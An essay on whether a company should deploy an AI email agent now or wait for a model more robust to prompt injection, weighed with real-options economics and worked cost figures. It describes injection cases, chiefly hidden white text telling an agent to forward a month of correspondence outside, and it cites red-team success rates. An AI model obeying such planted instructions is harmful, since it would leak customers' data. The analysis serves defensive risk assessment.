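# Deciding whether to deploy an AI model now or wait for a more robust one

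## The choice and what it depends on

An organisation that wants to use an AI model (a deployer) can start with one available today or wait for a later one that may be more robust. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. An attacker who writes the right text can sometimes do this to current models. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, keep working on this weakness, so a deployer, which often had no part in building the model, has some reason to expect the next version to be more robust. While it waits, though, it goes without whatever the model would have done for it.

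A mid-sized company might want an AI agent to read the few hundred emails it gets each day from customers and suppliers, look up the relevant order or invoice, and reply. The agent would need access to the inbox and customer records, and the ability to send mail. Someone could then send the company a message containing a line of white text on a white background that tells whoever reads it to collect the last month's correspondence and forward it to an outside address. An employee wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it with the rest of the message and sometimes comply.

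Attackers already write such emails. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) describes phishing messages that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, which the security firm Barracuda found. A few months earlier, in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that phishing led an agent running on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, to expose its user's data.

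### Models, agents and releases

Here, a model is a large language model, a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself it only produces text. An agent is a model plus software that connects it to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a database. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

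AI developers released new models quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These Opus releases were six to ten weeks apart, and other Claude models came out between and after them, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI kept a similar pace. The site endoflife.date, which tracks how long software stays in support, lists GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April, GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

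Google's recent releases show how far a schedule can slip. According to Schwuchow's *Gemini 4 kommt bald* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro was meant to fill a gap in the summer but never came out, and Google spent about a year on its next flagship. Google released that model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026) and to everyone else on 13 October (Google, customer change log, 2026). Three more Gemini 4 models followed in November (EconoTimes, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*, 2026).

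### Prompt injection

The white-text email is an example of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model obeys them. It works because the company's own instruction ("answer customers' questions, be polite") and the stranger's message reach the model as one continuous stream. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The post gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the candidate's data becomes an instruction.

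Databases have a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Developers prevent it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers can train it to rank its operator's instructions above anything in an email, put markers around outside material, or screen that material for attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but according to David C, they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

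David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case, but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". If that is right, a company that waits has a decent chance of getting a model that fails less often, but may never get one that is immune.

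The damage from a successful injection depends on the agent's tools. In the worst case, David C notes, it is as if the company had given the attacker those tools directly. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the test report published with the model), Anthropic describes access to private data combined with the ability to act for the user as especially dangerous. An email agent with full permissions has both. Attackers can also repeat the attack with little effort, because one text planted in a web page or shared document can affect every agent that reads it.

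### Measuring how often attacks work

Testers can measure an attack success rate in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is a set task, such as summarising a particular inbox, that the attacker may attack many times. The two rates can differ greatly. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

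Neither rate can be calculated from the other alone. If every attempt in that test had an equal and independent chance of working, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of the scenarios. It did so in only about one third, because the successes were clustered: some tasks had a weakness that the attacker found repeatedly, while most resisted every attempt. For the email company, the rate per attempt is relevant to the risk from a stranger who sends one message to ten thousand firms and moves on, while the rate per scenario is closer to the risk from someone who targets the company and keeps trying.

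The choice also depends on who is attacking. A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, and a model can do well on it while remaining open to new ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the system does. Anthropic's coding test used an adaptive attacker, an automated tool called Shade from the security company Gray Swan. However, the tool had developed its attacks against earlier models and then reused them on the new one, which may make the newest model look somewhat more robust than it is. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they want to break, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

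An agent that withstands attackers who get no replies may still fail against attackers who do. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment in which strangers emailed an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. But the attackers mostly worked blind, because Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply, to save money. After about 500 emails, the assistant also noted in its memory that it was probably looking at a security exercise. The emails were therefore hardly a random sample of what future attackers will send. If they had been, the result would put the success rate below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. Irarrázaval thinks twenty emails back and forth are more dangerous than twenty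 single emails, and a company that lets its agent answer email allows those longer exchanges.

### The model alone and the model with safeguards

Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, limits on what the agent can access, and a person who approves risky actions. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect the results of tool use before the model acts on them. In some products it also adds a classifier that blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attack must get past both. In Anthropic's browser test, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 alone with extended reasoning on, and none succeeded with both layers in place.

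A published rate is hard to use without knowing which of these it describes. For example, the same system card compares Claude models without added safeguards to other developers' models tested through their public services, which may have safeguards built in.

Safeguards can also improve while the model stays the same. In browser tests from November 2025, Anthropic found that its improved safeguards cut the rate for the older Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, while the newer Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% with no safeguards. A deployer waiting for a safer system could therefore get one through better safeguards or a new model, and the safeguards may come first.

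Unlike classifiers, permission limits do not depend on recognising the attack. An agent with no way to send data out cannot forward the customer records, whatever it has read. David C puts most weight on this type of safeguard.

### The options

The company could deploy the agent fully, giving it access to the inbox and records and letting it send replies without anyone checking each one. This gives the company the full benefit of the agent but also exposes it to all of the risk.

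The company could deploy the agent with narrow permissions. The agent might read email and draft replies for an employee to send, or it might answer from the public price list without access to customer files. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would give an agent that reads strangers' email only the tools the company would give a stranger, which rules out a good part of what the company wanted. Some products make a compromise fairly easy. Since 7 July 2026 Claude has been able to draft and send email through Microsoft 365, but Anthropic requires a Microsoft administrator to consent to the wider permissions and an administrator to switch the feature on for the organisation.

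A pilot is a small trial that lets the company learn more before making the full decision, while limiting its potential losses. The company might connect one low-stakes mailbox for a month and hire testers to send it hostile messages. The news site VentureBeat similarly suggests checking a vendor's security claims against independent attack tests for 30 days before giving an agent wider scope. The company runs a pilot to find something out, which distinguishes it from a narrow deployment, though the two may look alike from outside. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which results would make it go ahead.

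The company can instead wait, with its staff still answering the mail, and reconsider when the next model is out. Waiting makes most sense when there is something specific to wait for. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and in that case there is no obvious point at which the wait would end.

A company can also combine the options by letting the agent draft replies now and withholding permission to send them until a later model has passed its tests.

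### What the deployer has to estimate

The present benefit is what the agent would be worth per week or month if it started today. This includes the staff time it saves and the value of faster answers, minus the time spent checking its work. Narrow permissions usually reduce this benefit, and waiting means going without it until deployment.

The company has to weigh that against the present expected loss, which depends on how many hostile messages arrive, how often one works, and how much harm a successful one does. Published attack rates help only with how often one works, and they come from other people's test scenarios. The company has to estimate the rest from its own mail and records. Attacks can do harm even when they all fail. In Irarrázaval's experiment nothing leaked, but the emails ran up more than $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the assistant's account for three days.

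The choice also depends on how likely the next model is to be more robust, and by how much, on the company's kind of task and with the safeguards the company would actually use. Some attacks will probably still succeed. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by PromptArmor, a security vendor with some interest in the result, includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

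The company needs to estimate separately when the next model will be available, because waiting eight weeks gives up far less than waiting a year. Google's customers in 2026 could easily have planned for an eight-week wait and faced a year-long one. A model may also be announced some time before the company can use it. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accompanied OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and general release followed about two weeks later. Access can even be interrupted after launch, as when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it in June and restored it on 1 July.

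A company that deploys now can still move to the next model later, but it has to pay the upgrade cost, which is what it spends on rewriting instructions, repeating the security tests and dealing with replies that have changed in small ways. If that cost is low, the company loses little by starting early. It cannot always avoid upgrading, because developers retire old models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to stop working on 11 December 2026, according to endoflife.date. Google automatically routes requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller models, to that model's successor, so a deployer can end up running a model it never tested.

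Last, the company has to ask whether it could undo the harm. It can switch the agent off in a minute and apologize for a clumsy reply, but it cannot take back a customer file once someone else has it. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", discusses irreversible harm in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, a comment on Irarrázaval's experiment under the same title. Willison accepts that developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying where one could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

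Harm of this sort gives waiting a value beyond the better model itself. The option value of waiting is the value of deciding later, with more information, before making a commitment that is hard to undo. For the email company, nearly all of that value comes from the agent's access to customer records and its ability to send email. If the agent has neither, the company could fix almost anything that went wrong, so it has much less reason to wait.

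## When one better model is expected

The email company can put rough numbers on its estimates. The figures for the agent are hypothetical, but a real company would need the same ones.

With access to the customer records and permission to send mail, the agent is worth $50,000 a month in staff time and faster answers. Strangers send it 200 hostile messages a month. About 0.5% of these, or one a month, succeed, and each success costs the company $40,000 on average. That leaves a net benefit of $10,000 a month. Installing the agent costs $200,000, and the company plans 24 months ahead.

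The developer will release a new model at the end of month 6. The company thinks there is a 60% chance that this model will cut the attack success rate to 0.2% and a 40% chance that it will be no more robust than the old one. In the first case, successful attacks would fall to 0.4 a month and monthly losses to $16,000, so the monthly net benefit would rise to $34,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the company does not discount future money (a dollar in month 24 counts the same as a dollar today) and cares only about the average outcome.

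### Deploying now or waiting

If the company deploys today and never changes the model, it earns 24 × $10,000 = $240,000, pays $200,000 and keeps $40,000. A company that invests whenever expected benefits exceed costs would deploy today based on this figure alone.

This figure is too low because the company can replace the model at month 6. Suppose reinstalling costs the full $200,000 again. If the new model is better, replacing the old one adds $24,000 a month for the remaining 18 months, which is $432,000, or $232,000 after the second installation. The option to replace the model is therefore worth 0.6 × $232,000 = $139,200 on average, and deploying now is worth $40,000 + $139,200 = $179,200.

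A company that waits earns nothing for six months. If the new model is better, the company installs it, earns 18 × $34,000 = $612,000 and keeps $412,000 after paying for installation. If it isn't, the remaining 18 months would bring in $180,000, less than the cost of installation, so the company installs nothing. Waiting is worth 0.6 × $412,000 = $247,200, or $68,000 more than deploying now.

Most of the advantage of waiting comes from paying for one installation instead of two. If the better model arrives, the company that waited has missed $60,000 of net benefit but saved $200,000, so it is $140,000 ahead. If the better model doesn't arrive, the company is $40,000 behind because it missed the profit today's agent would have brought. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.6 × $140,000 − 0.4 × $40,000 = $68,000 again.

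For any probability *p* of a better model, deploying now is worth $40,000 + $232,000*p* and waiting is worth $412,000*p*. Waiting is therefore worth more when *p* is above 40,000/180,000, or about 22%. The company doesn't need a very accurate forecast, because it should wait whether it puts the chance at 30% or 90%.

Waiting would still be the better choice if the model came out at month 12, or even as late as about month 16. A full year's delay, to month 18, would leave only six months to recover the cost of installation, so a company that knew of the delay in advance should deploy now. A company that finds out halfway through the wait is worse off, because today's agent no longer has time to pay for itself if it is deployed in month 4 or later.

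### What an upgrade costs

The second installation would probably cost less than $200,000, because the company has already connected the mailbox, set up access to the records and trained its staff, and may not have to do much of that again. If the upgrade costs *U*, deploying now is worth $40,000 + 0.6 × ($432,000 − *U*), as long as the upgrade is worth buying. The value of waiting stays at $247,200, since a company that waits never upgrades.

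| Upgrade cost | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if the chance of a better model exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $299,200 | $247,200 | never |
| $60,000 | $263,200 | $247,200 | never |
| $100,000 | $239,200 | $247,200 | 50% |
| $150,000 | $209,200 | $247,200 | 31% |
| $200,000 | $179,200 | $247,200 | 22% |

At a 60% chance of a better model, deploying now and waiting are worth the same when the upgrade costs about $87,000, or 43% of the cost of the original installation. Below that, the company should deploy now. If the upgrade costs less than $60,000, it should deploy now regardless of its forecast for the next model, because the agent earns more than that in its first six months. So before debating forecasts, the company would do well to find out how much of the installation it would have to repeat. It can largely work this out itself, whereas the next model's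 robustness depends on the developer.

If installation is also free, the decision depends only on whether the current model's net benefit is positive, not on the forecast. Deploying now is then worth $240,000 + 0.6 × $432,000 = $499,200. A company that waits takes whichever model is better at month 6 and gets 0.6 × $612,000 + 0.4 × $180,000 = $439,200. The $60,000 difference is the net benefit of the first six months, and it is the same at any probability. If 300 hostile messages arrived each month instead of 200, the agent would lose $10,000 a month today, and the company should leave it off until a better model arrives, however likely that is.

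Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, prove something similar for a firm that can open and close a project as often as it likes. If the firm gets all its money back each time it closes, it should open whenever current revenue covers the current cost of the capital (interest and depreciation). Uncertainty about future prices doesn't affect the timing. They also find that even slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones. By contrast, an upgrade cost of up to $60,000 doesn't change the email company's decision. I think this is because prices in their model change constantly, so a firm may have to pay its switching cost repeatedly, while the email company faces a single release.

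### Option value

Economists call the right to make an investment later a real option, by analogy with financial options. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will go to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises has an expected gain of 0.5 × ($1,650 − $800)/1.1 = $386. It loses the first year's sale, but avoids paying $800 for a factory that may turn out to be worth $550.

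The $86 difference is the value of being able to decide next year. Pindyck compares the opportunity to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the full cost of building today is $800 plus the $386 the firm could have had by waiting. That total, $1,186, exceeds the $1,100 the factory is worth.

As with the email agent, there are cut-offs. Waiting is better if the factory costs more than $642 or, at the original cost of $800, if the chance of a price rise is below 88%. But a higher chance of a price rise is a reason to build now, because an existing factory benefits from the higher price at no extra cost. The email company has more reason to wait when a better model is more likely, because it would have to pay to upgrade an existing agent.

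Dixit and Pindyck argue in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a standard book on the subject, that the usual rule of investing when benefits exceed costs implicitly assumes either that the firm can undo the investment and recover its money or that it must invest now or never. Davis and Cairns accept the now-or-never case but reject the reversible one, because a firm that can undo everything doesn't need to forecast future income.

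McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculate how far a project's value should exceed its cost before a firm invests. They assume that the value moves randomly, as a share price does, and that the firm can start the project at any time. The firm should invest once the ratio of value to cost reaches *b*/(*b* − 1), where *b* depends on the interest rate, the variance of the project's growth rate and its expected growth. If expected growth is zero and the variance equals the interest rate (2% for both, say), *b* is 2, the positive solution of *b*² − *b* − 2 = 0. A risk-neutral firm should then wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel also point out that waiting would have no value if the firm could always recover its costs.

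The email agent's ratio today is 1.2. The company shouldn't apply the factor of two directly, because its opportunity ends after 24 months and its uncertainty is mostly about one release. Still, a ratio of 1.2 is a fairly weak reason to commit.

Uncertainty explains only part of the advantage of waiting. If the company had to commit today to installing whatever was available at month 6, it would lose $20,000 in the bad case, and waiting would be worth $247,200 − 0.4 × $20,000 = $239,200. The option to refuse the new model at month 6 is therefore worth only $8,000. The rest of the advantage comes from expecting a better model and paying only once. The option would be worth more to a company with a worse bad case, such as a new model that drew more attacks than the old one.

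### Deploy, pilot or wait

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, adds a pilot to the choice. The September paper describes a firm that acts at two dates. At the first, it deploys, runs a pilot or waits. At the second, it sees how good AI has become. Its earnings in each period are *A* × *k* × *m*, where *m* is the quality of the available AI, *k* is the firm's own ability to use it (usable data, trained staff, ways to check the output) and *A* is the economic scale of the task. AI quality at the second date is *M*, which is uncertain and has an average of *μ*. Full deployment costs *I*, and *δ* discounts the second period. The three values are:

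Deploy = *Akm* − *I* + *δA*(*k* + *d*)[*m* + *ρ*(*μ* − *m*)]

Wait = *δ* × the average of max(*AkM* − *I*, 0)

Pilot = −*p* + *δ* × the average of max(*A*(*k* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)

A firm that deploys earns money immediately and gains *d* in ability from running the system, but its system captures only a share *ρ* of the later improvement in AI. A firm that waits earns nothing at first and deploys at the second date only if that is profitable, so it can't lose money. A firm that runs a pilot pays *p*, gains *ℓ* in ability, and then decides whether to deploy at the second date, just as the waiting firm does.

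The share *ρ*, which Tewari calls modularity, plays roughly the same role as the upgrade cost. For the email company, the possible improvement is worth 0.6 × $432,000 = $259,200 on average. With a $200,000 upgrade cost, the company keeps $139,200 of this, or 54%. Deploying now would be the better choice only if it kept about 80%.

Tewari proves that more uncertainty about *M*, with the average unchanged, never lowers the value of waiting or piloting, usually raises it, and doesn't affect the value of deploying. A firm that is waiting or piloting can refuse to deploy if AI turns out worse than expected, and still gets the full gain if it turns out better. A firm that has already deployed is exposed to both the gains and the losses, which average out. But this result depends partly on Tewari's assumption that a firm makes no further decisions after deploying, so it can't switch the system off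 or pay for a new one. The email company can do both. The right to reinstall raised its value of deploying from $40,000 to $179,200, so more uncertainty could help it even after it had deployed.

Faster expected progress can also make deploying today less attractive relative to waiting. Each unit of extra quality raises the value of waiting by *δAk* times the probability that the firm will end up deploying, and raises the value of deploying now by *δA*(*k* + *d*)*ρ*. If *ρ* is low, the value of waiting can rise more. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". For the email company, at a 20% chance of a better model, deploying now is worth $86,400 and waiting is worth $82,400, so the company should deploy. At 60% it should wait, even though both options have become more valuable.

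Tewari's numerical example sets *A* = 1, *k* = 0.8, *m* = 1, *I* = 2, *δ* = 0.95, *d* = 0.2, *ℓ* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.12. If expected future quality is 1.8 and the installed system captures 20% of the improvement, deploying is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.16 = −0.098. Two rows of the table show how the three values change when progress is faster:

| Expected future quality | Share captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
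|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

All three values rise, but the pilot's rises most. With expected quality at 1.8, deploying a system that captured 80% of the improvement would be worth 0.358, making it the best choice. The break-even share is about 66% when expected quality is 1.4, falls to about 48% at 1.8 and rises to about 73% at 2.4. Moderate progress makes deploying now easier to justify because a flexible system captures a larger improvement, but very fast progress makes it harder because the pilot gains even more. Tewari found this pattern with these numbers and doesn't claim that it holds in general.

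A pilot is better than waiting if the ability it builds adds more value to the later decision than the pilot costs. In the first row, the added value is about 0.22, so a pilot that costs 0.12 is worth running. Tewari stresses that the ability has to carry over to a new model. Knowing which customer emails need human judgment would carry over, but a polished demonstration built around one model's quirks probably wouldn't.

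I'm less convinced by the numbers. They assume that the firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment, and that the pilot costs 6% as much. If the firm learned only as much from the pilot as from deployment (*ℓ* = 0.2), the limit would fall to about 0.06, the pilot would be worth −0.045, and the firm would do better to wait. Tewari says the values are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from real firms. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI and enterprise software, and discloses possible investments that the subject could affect. Anyone can check the algebra, but this possible conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with the choice of inputs.

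Tewari combines capability, cost, reliability and security in one number, *M*. This is a further problem for a company worried about prompt injection, because the next model could easily be much better at answering customers but no better at ignoring an attacker's instructions.

### What a pilot is worth

Tewari's pilot builds ability but doesn't reveal anything. The email company mainly wants to find out how often attacks would work on its own mail.

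Crouzet and Eberly (2026) note that the usual case for delay assumes that information arrives even if the firm doesn't invest. That assumption is reasonable for the price of materials, but a drug company learns whether a drug works only by running trials. They show that in such cases, more uncertainty can lead firms to invest more. The email company faces both kinds of uncertainty. It will hear about the new model whatever it does, but it has to test its agent to learn how its own setup holds up.

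Suppose the 0.5% success rate is an average, and the true rate on this company's mail is equally likely to be 0.25% or 0.75%. A better model would cut either rate by 60%. Today's agent brings in $30,000 a month at the low rate and loses $10,000 a month at the high rate. Without a pilot, waiting is still worth $247,200.

Now suppose a one-month pilot would reveal the true rate. If the rate is low, the company should deploy immediately, earning 23 × $30,000 − $200,000 = $490,000, plus $9,600 for the chance of a worthwhile upgrade. If the rate is high, it should wait, which is worth 0.6 × (18 × $26,000 − $200,000) = $160,800. The average of the two is $330,200, so the company should be willing to pay up to $83,000 for the pilot. A month of full deployment would also reveal the rate, but the company would have to spend $200,000 on installation first. Even if it switched the agent off after a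 bad first month, this option would be worth only $240,200.

A real pilot can only estimate the rate. The company would learn very little from a month of ordinary mail, since 200 hostile messages would produce an average of 0.5 successful attacks at the low rate and 1.5 at the high rate. Testers who sent 2,000 hostile messages would expect 5 or 15 successes. If the company treated ten or more as a sign of the high rate, it would be wrong about 3% of the time when the rate was low and 7% of the time when it was high. These error rates assume that attacks succeed independently. In Anthropic's coding test, successes clustered, so the testers should cover many kinds of email instead of sending 2,000 variations of one.

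Ulu and Smith (2009), in *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption*, study when to stop collecting information. In each period, a buyer adopts a technology, rejects it or pays for more evidence. They build on an earlier model by McCardle, in which the buyer adopts if the expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects if it is below a lower one, and keeps looking in between. As the estimate becomes more precise, the thresholds get closer until they meet at the cost of adoption. The company should therefore require a very good result to commit early in a pilot, but only a modest one later. Ulu and Smith also let the technology itself change, and find that better prospects for future versions make waiting more attractive.

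### Large losses and attackers who respond

So far the company has cared only about averages. With today's model it would suffer an average of 24 successful attacks over 24 months, but if attacks succeed independently, there is about a 37% chance of 26 or more, enough to turn the expected $40,000 profit into a loss. If the company waits and installs a better model at month 6, the chance of losing money on that model is below one in a thousand.

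A company that dislikes risk therefore has more reason to wait than one that considers only the averages. *Risk Aversion and Real Options* finds more generally that risk aversion gives investors a reason to delay and lowers the value of projects. In the published version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel (1986) assume risk-averse investors who are well diversified, so bad luck at one firm hardly matters to them. The owner of a mid-sized company usually isn't well diversified.

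A company that looks only at the average cost per attack can also miss the risk of a catastrophic loss. Suppose one successful attack in a hundred costs $2 million and the others cost about $20,000 each. The average is still $40,000, so the expected values don't change. But the chance of at least one $2 million loss is 21% over 24 months with today's model, compared to 7% over 18 months with the better one. If such a loss would bankrupt the company, its real cost is more than $2 million, because the company also loses everything it would have earned afterwards. Customers whose files leak are harmed too, and some of that harm never appears in the company's accounts. A pilot would almost certainly miss this risk, since an attack this costly happens about once in a hundred months.

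Narrower permissions deal with this more directly than a better model does. Suppose that without access to customer files the agent is worth $45,000 a month instead of $50,000, but a successful attack costs only $20,000 on average. The net benefit today rises to $25,000 a month. With these permissions, deploying now is worth $409,600 and waiting is worth $379,600, so deploying now becomes the better choice.

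A firm that might lose its opportunity by waiting should act sooner, unlike one that might be ruined by acting, which should wait longer. McDonald and Siegel consider a project that may suddenly become worthless while the firm is still deciding, for example because a rival launches a better product. This risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In their example where the required ratio is 2, a 3% yearly chance of such a collapse lowers it to 1.56.

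Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that attackers send 200 messages a month whatever happens. In Tewari's model, deploying AI doesn't change its quality, just as building a factory doesn't change widget prices, but attackers may well send more messages when their attacks succeed. If every successful attack brings ten more hostile messages in each later month, the number sent to today's model grows by 5% a month, and by month 6 the agent costs more than it brings in. A company that deploys now, switches the agent off at that point and reinstalls it if a better model arrives would lose about $13,000 on average, instead of gaining $179,200. The average gain from waiting falls much less, from $247,200 to about $214,000, because fewer attacks succeed against the better model, so hostile messages increase more slowly.

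I made up the figure of ten messages, and I don't know of good data on how strongly attackers respond. Published attack success rates don't measure this, because testers decide how many attempts to make. Waiting also protects the company only if attackers respond to its own agent. If they respond to how profitable attacks are across all companies, other deployers' losses will bring more hostile mail to every company, including those that waited.

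## When better models keep coming

So far, the email company and the firm in Tewari's model have each had only one release to wait for. In reality, each release is followed by another, and the argument for waiting applies again. Anthropic released a new Opus model every six to ten weeks in 2026, so a company that always waited for the next one would never have deployed one.

Economists discussed this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1976 Nathan Rosenberg argued that buyers in many markets are strongly influenced by their expectations "concerning the timing and significance of future improvements" (quoted in Weiss, 1994, *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*). If so, a firm may put off buying a profitable machine because it expects a better one soon, not because it is timid or badly informed.

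### A release every quarter

Suppose the email company now receives 400 hostile messages a month, twice as many as before. The agent is still worth $50,000 a month, but successful attacks would cost $80,000 a month. The developer releases a new model every three months, and each release halves the loss. The company again plans 24 months ahead.

First, suppose it can install the agent only once and must keep the same model until month 24. These are the totals before the cost of installation:

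| Start | Monthly loss from attacks | Monthly net benefit | Months of use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $80,000 | −$30,000 | 24 | −$720,000 |
| Month 3 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 21 | $210,000 |
| Month 6 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 18 | $540,000 |
| Month 9 | $10,000 | $40,000 | 15 | $600,000 |
| Month 12 | $5,000 | $45,000 | 12 | $540,000 |
| Month 15 | $2,500 | $47,500 | 9 | $427,500 |

The best time to deploy is month 9. At month 6, waiting another quarter costs the company $90,000 in net benefit, but the next model earns $10,000 a month more for 15 months, or $150,000. At month 9, waiting another quarter costs $120,000 and gains only $60,000. Waiting stops being worthwhile because each halving saves less than the one before, each quarter of delay costs more, and the company has less time left to use the better model.

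A company can easily miss this if it compares the models instead of the deployment dates. The month 9 model would earn $960,000 in its first 24 months of use, and the month 12 model would earn $1,080,000, but this comparison leaves out the three extra months without an agent. The next model always looks better when compared this way, so a company that relied on the comparison would wait forever.

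Some kinds of progress would justify a very long wait. If the monthly net benefit doubled with every release, a company that could install only once should wait until three or six months of its plan were left, however long the plan was. If it also extended the plan every year, it would never start. Better robustness alone can't have this effect, because even an agent that resists every attack is worth only $50,000 a month, a limit that doesn't apply to more capable models.

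The month 9 date also depends on the forecast. Suppose that at month 6 the company thinks the next release will either halve the loss or be no better than the current one. It should then wait only if it puts the chance that the release halves the loss above 60%. If the improvement is certain but arrives more than six weeks late, the company would have done better to deploy at month 6.

With free upgrades, the company should start at month 3, when the net benefit first turns positive, and install every later model as it comes out. This is worth $811,875. Most companies will be somewhere between these two cases:

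| Cost of each upgrade | Best start | Best upgrades | Total before first installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Month 3 | Every release | $811,875 |
| $20,000 | Month 3 | Months 6, 9 and 15 | $727,500 |
| $60,000 | Month 6 | Month 12 | $660,000 |
| $150,000 | Month 9 | None | $600,000 |

The company should start at month 3 if an upgrade costs less than $30,000, at month 6 if it costs between $30,000 and $120,000, and at month 9 if it costs more. As with a single release, the cheaper the upgrade, the earlier the company should start.

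### How far behind to fall

A company that already runs an agent faces the same question at every release. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, modeled a firm in this position. The firm knows how good its own technology and the best available technology are, but not when the next improvement will arrive or how large it will be. In each period an improvement arrives with some probability, and its size is random but never negative. The firm can upgrade as often as it likes, always at the same price.

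Balcer and Lippman find that the firm should upgrade whenever the gap between the best available technology and its own exceeds a threshold, and ignore smaller gaps, even some that would repay the cost of an upgrade. For example, the email company skips the month 9 release, although upgrading would cost $60,000 and save $10,000 a month for 15 months, or $150,000. A better model arrives three months later, and the best plan that includes the month 9 upgrade is worth $22,500 less than the plan that skips it.

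The threshold rises when the firm expects faster progress. Hoppe (2002) reports in the survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* that, in Balcer and Lippman's model, the mere announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of the current technology.

A version without uncertainty shows why the threshold moves. Suppose the best available model becomes worth *g* dollars a month more every month, and an upgrade costs *U*. A firm that upgrades every *T* months pays *U*/*T* a month for upgrades and loses an average of *gT*/2 a month by running an older model. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*U*/*g*), which means upgrading when the best model is worth √(2*Ug*) a month more than the firm's current one. If *U* is $50,000 and *g* is $1,000, the firm should upgrade every ten months, when this gap reaches $10,000 a month. If progress is four times as fast, the firm should wait until the gap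 reaches $20,000 a month, which takes only five months. So a firm that expects faster progress should skip more of the small improvements but upgrade more often.

### Uncertain prices and repeat purchases

Balcer and Lippman assume a constant price and a technology that never gets worse. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) drops both assumptions. In its model, price and quality change randomly, may move together, and may get better or worse. Smith and Ulu compare three buyers. The first buys whenever lifetime benefits exceed the cost and never considers waiting. The second can wait but can buy only once, and the third can wait and buy repeatedly.

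The two buyers who can wait never adopt earlier than the first buyer, and often adopt later. If quality never falls, the repeat buyer is willing to adopt whenever the one-time buyer is, so a company that can upgrade but treats its decision as a single purchase will tend to wait too long. For example, if the email company could upgrade for $20,000 but used the first table, it would start at month 9 instead of month 3.

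This result can fail if quality sometimes falls. Smith and Ulu give an example with three periods, where the buyer's old technology is worth 1 per period. The new version sold today is worth 2.8 per period and costs 3. The next period's version is worth 2 per period and is free, and the last period's is worth 3 and is also free. A one-time buyer should buy today, for a total of 5.4. A repeat buyer should wait and take both free versions, for a total of 6. A deployer might face a similar choice if a cheaper model came out that was less robust than the current one.

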